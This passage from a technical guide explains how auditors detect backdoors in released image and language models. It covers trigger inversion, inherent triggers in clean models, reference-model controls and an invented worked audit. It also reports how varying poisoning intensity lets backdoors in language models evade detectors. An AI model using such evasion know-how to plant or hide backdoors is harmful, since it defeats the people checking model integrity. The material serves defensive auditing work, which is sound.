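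False alarms can also be more common on public models than on the models researchers train for their own experiments. For *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 image classifiers from the internet and ran Neural Cleanse on some that they had good reason to think were clean. It flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those trained on photographs of house numbers. One of the supposed triggers covered the outline of a bird, and another covered the shape of an 8. If 1% of models had a backdoor, a detector with a 20.9% false-alarm rate would be right about fewer than 5% of the models it flagged, even if it never missed a backdoor.

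### What to do after a flag

The auditor needs evidence of a different kind, and can look for it in this order:

1. Repeat the comparison under the other recipes fixed beforehand, in case the first guess was wrong.
2. Ask the publisher for training logs, seeds or intermediate checkpoints. A log can settle which recipe is right, and checkpoints allow the auditor to replay segments.
3. Search for inputs on which the suspect disagrees with every reference run.
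4. Use those inputs, or a separate search, to reconstruct a candidate trigger.
5. Measure the candidate's attack success rate on the suspect and on the reference models.

For the third step, the auditor can run all the models on a large and varied set of inputs, including some that belong to none of the models' classes. The auditor then counts the inputs where the suspect's label differs from every reference model's. Honestly trained models will have some of these inputs too, so the auditor should do the same count for each reference model. A group of similar inputs that all get the same odd label is more informative than the total.

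Reconstructing a trigger from the model, as Neural Cleanse does, is called trigger inversion. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes it as an optimisation problem. A common version changes each image $x$ to

$$x' = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask that says how much of the pattern to apply at each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search adjusts both to minimise

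$$L(f(x'), t) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

averaged over the images. Here $f$ is the model, $t$ is the target class, $L$ is the loss, and $\lambda$ penalises large masks.

This can work well when the trigger is a patch. Reese and colleagues optimised small patches on backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and examined those that worked more than 80% of the time. Of the patches made for a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. One patch even reproduced the effect of a photo filter. The reconstructed trigger therefore may not look like the attacker's, and the auditor shouldn't claim that it does.

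With text, the candidate trigger may come from the weights, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The method returns one token, such as "ledger", and Khilar suggests the auditor can try the obvious longer phrases and confirm the backdoor in minutes. Finding triggers by running a language model has been harder. Khilar cites a contest on Pythia models in which the recall of gradient-based searches was about 0.16, roughly what random sampling of sentences achieved.

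### Clean models have triggers too

A trigger that works on the suspect model is not by itself evidence of tampering, because models can have triggers that nobody planted. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 54 ordinary models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text. They found 315 of these triggers, which they call inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model.

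One of the models was a VGG16 image classifier from PyTorch's official website. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, made it give the same wrong label to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, patches of this kind worked 88% of the time on average and at least 75% of the time on every model. Some of the 315 inherent backdoors are less surprising, since one type of trigger replaces half the picture with part of another picture. But detectors like Neural Cleanse look for small patches like these, and Neural Cleanse found 24 of the 315.

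The reference models must therefore serve as controls. A candidate that also works on them can be explained by the declared data and recipe alone, but one that works only on the suspect probably can't.

Tao and colleagues provide some evidence that this comparison works. They trained three models, each on a random 80% of CIFAR-10, found a patch trigger on each, and tried all three triggers on all three models:

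| Trigger found on | Success on model 0 | Success on model 1 | Success on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

The triggers were all mostly blue pixels, and none lost more than about 12 points when moved to another model. These weaknesses seem to come largely from the dataset, so models trained honestly on the same data have them too.

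By contrast, when Berta and colleagues tested images with planted triggers, clean models put them in the target class only about as often as chance would predict, while poisoned models did so about 90% of the time. An auditor should expect a somewhat smaller difference, because the researchers had left out the images most likely to fool a clean model.

### Why this test is less sensitive to the recipe

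A wrong guess about the weight decay changes a model's outputs slightly on thousands of inputs, and a model distance adds up these changes. But the wrong guess should not make a clean model label pictures of cups as ships. The attack success rate measures one specific behaviour like this, and a planted trigger's success rate can be 80 percentage points higher on the suspect than on honest models.

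The remaining danger is that an inherent trigger works on the suspect but fails on the reference models because they were trained with the wrong recipe. Tao and colleagues tested something close to this by retraining a ResNet-18 with one setting changed at a time. Changing the number of epochs, the learning rate or the weight decay made little difference to triggers they had found on other models. Smaller batches lowered the triggers' success rate by around 20%, but it stayed at roughly 50% or more, far above the 10% expected by chance. Changing the optimiser or schedule noticeably affected some triggers.

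A difference in architecture matters more. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, although one found on the transformer worked 72.4% of the time on the ResNet-50, compared with 80.4% on the transformer itself. The reference models should therefore have the same architecture as the suspect model.

Selection also biases the comparison. The auditor built the trigger to work on the suspect, so it will usually work best there even if the suspect is clean. To measure this advantage, the auditor should run the same search on each reference model and see how much the success rate of the resulting triggers drops on the other reference models. The auditor should also measure the final success rates on inputs that were not used in the search.

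Without reference models, the auditor can examine the trigger's effect inside the suspect model. *EX-RAY* (2021) checks whether a trigger changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes, and if so, counts the trigger as natural. This method is a weaker substitute, at least for semantic backdoors. On ordinarily trained Imagenette models, Berta and colleagues got a Youden's J of at most 0.21 with this method, compared with 0.86 for the reference pool.

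### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a trigger doesn't rule out a backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNICORN* that inversion methods usually assume a particular type of trigger. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports tests in which Neural Cleanse did well on BadNets patches but failed on more complex attacks.

The attacker can also make a trigger harder to find by changing how intensely the model trains on the poisoned examples. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, compared three versions of the same attack:

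- Moderate training poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%.
- Conservative training poisoned only 0.5%, halved the learning rate, and used the same stopping rule.
- Aggressive training poisoned 3%, used five times the moderate learning rate, and continued for 200 epochs.

They then measured how many of the backdoored models several detectors caught. Some of the results were:

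| Model | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO, a trigger search | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | DBS, a trigger search | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Classifier trained on weight statistics | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Classifier trained on weight statistics | 77% | 17% | 7% |

The effect wasn't universal. In the main experiments, on RoBERTa-Base, conservative and aggressive training both made detection harder in 12 of 18 settings.

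Yan and colleagues explain the failures using the loss around the true trigger. After conservative training, the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the trigger and still fail to identify it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and nearby candidates gave almost no indication of where to search next.

The backdoors still worked, with an average attack success rate of at least 74% in every setting of the RoBERTa-Base experiments. So although training intensity makes a trigger harder to find, a good candidate is still easy to test. An auditor who trains poisoned models to set a threshold should vary the intensity, since a threshold based only on moderate attacks may miss attacks trained at other intensities.

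### A worked audit

The following audit is invented, apart from the running time of Neural Cleanse. A publisher releases a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The documentation gives the optimiser, learning rate, schedule and number of epochs, but not the weight decay or augmentation. One training run takes half a GPU-hour.

The auditor settles on three candidate recipes and lodges the plan with a colleague:

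- Recipe A has a weight decay of 0.0005, with random crops and flips.
- Recipe B has a weight decay of 0.0001, with random crops and flips.
- Recipe C has a weight decay of 0.0005, with flips only.

The auditor trains 19 clean models with each recipe, plus two poisoned ones to check that the test can detect a backdoor. The auditor then scores the models on the test images with the Szeged method, comparing each model with all the others. All six poisoned models score above the clean models in their pools.

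| Recipe | Clean models' scores | Suspect's score | Standard deviations above the clean average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.041 to 0.059 | 0.085 | 7 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.044 to 0.062 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.049 to 0.071 | 0.078 | 3 | 0.05 |

The suspect is the most distant model in all three comparisons, so the largest p-value is 0.05 and the auditor flags the suspect. If 1% of such models have a backdoor, a model flagged at this level has at most a 17% chance of having one, even if the test never misses a backdoor.

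The publisher replies with a training log that predates the audit and shows recipe B. There are no intermediate checkpoints, so the auditor can't replay any segments.

Next, the auditor runs Neural Cleanse on the suspect model and finds a small patch that makes it classify 91% of images as "bird". The same patch works 78% to 94% of the time on the 19 reference models trained with recipe B. It is an inherent trigger, so the auditor drops it. Without the reference models, the auditor could have used the patch as the main evidence against the publisher.

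The auditor then runs the models on the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-100. The suspect gives 460 of them a label that no recipe-B model gives them. When the auditor repeats the comparison with each reference model in the suspect's place, the count is between 60 and 110. Of the suspect's 460 photographs, 360 show bottles, bowls, cans, cups or plates, and the suspect labels all 360 "ship".

To test this candidate, the auditor collects 500 new photographs of such objects from another source. The suspect labels 440 of them "ship", a success rate of 88%. The rate is 3% to 12% for the recipe-B models and 2% to 15% for all 57 clean models, so the result doesn't depend on which recipe is right. The candidate therefore works at least 76 points better on the suspect than on any recipe-B model. When the auditor runs the same search on each recipe-B model, no candidate works more than 13 points better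 on that model than on all the others.

The auditor concludes that the suspect has a behaviour that the declared training doesn't explain. The whole audit takes about 37 GPU-hours:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 57 clean training runs | 28.5 |
| 6 poisoned training runs | 3.0 |
| Neural Cleanse on the suspect and 19 reference models | 4.5 |
| Distances, searches and success rates | 1.0 |
| Total | 37.0 |

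The Neural Cleanse figure uses the 802 seconds that Zhang and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. If the publisher had stated the weight decay and augmentation from the start, the auditor would have needed 19 clean runs instead of 57.

### What the same audit costs for a larger model

Repeating the training of Open-1B, the 1.6-billion-weight language model, would take 48 GPUs for 27.8 days:

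$$48 \times 27.8 \times 24 \approx 32{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

One repeat therefore takes more than 850 times as long as the entire invented audit. One repeat is enough for Open-1B because it should match the original exactly. For a similar model trained with ordinary software, each run would be faster, at roughly 4,700 GPU-hours, but a pool of 19 runs would take about 89,000 GPU-hours.

An auditor who can't afford that can test a candidate trigger on existing models. Inherent triggers often carry over between models trained on the same data, so other publishers' models can serve as rough controls at almost no cost. A trigger that works on several of them is probably inherent. One that works only on the suspect model deserves more attention, but differences in architecture or training data could also explain the result. Somebody may have tampered with the controls too.

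### Verdicts an auditor can defend

The auditor should report only what they measured. Even the ships in the invented audit don't prove intent, because the publisher may have added a second dataset and mixed up its labels, or someone else may have changed the file. The auditor can prove that the behaviour exists and that honest training with the stated recipes didn't produce it.

| Result | Wording |
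|---|---|
| The suspect falls within the pool | "This model is no more unusual than 19 models trained honestly with the declared recipe. The test would not detect every backdoor." |
| An exact replay matches | "The declared code, data and seed produce exactly this file. This does not rule out a backdoor in the code or data." |
| The suspect matches only after the publisher discloses a new detail | "The model did not match the original candidate recipes. It matches a recipe in a log that predates the audit." |
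| The suspect matches no recipe, and no trigger turns up | "This model differs from honest models trained with each of three recipes. The cause is unknown and may be an undisclosed training detail." |
| A trigger works on the suspect and the reference models | "A small patch makes this model fail, but it has the same effect on models trained honestly on this data. It is a security weakness and not evidence of tampering." |
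| A trigger works only on the suspect | "This model labels 88% of new pictures of food containers as ships. None of 57 honestly trained models does so for more than 15%. The declared training does not explain this behaviour, which would work as a backdoor. The audit does not show who introduced it or why." |
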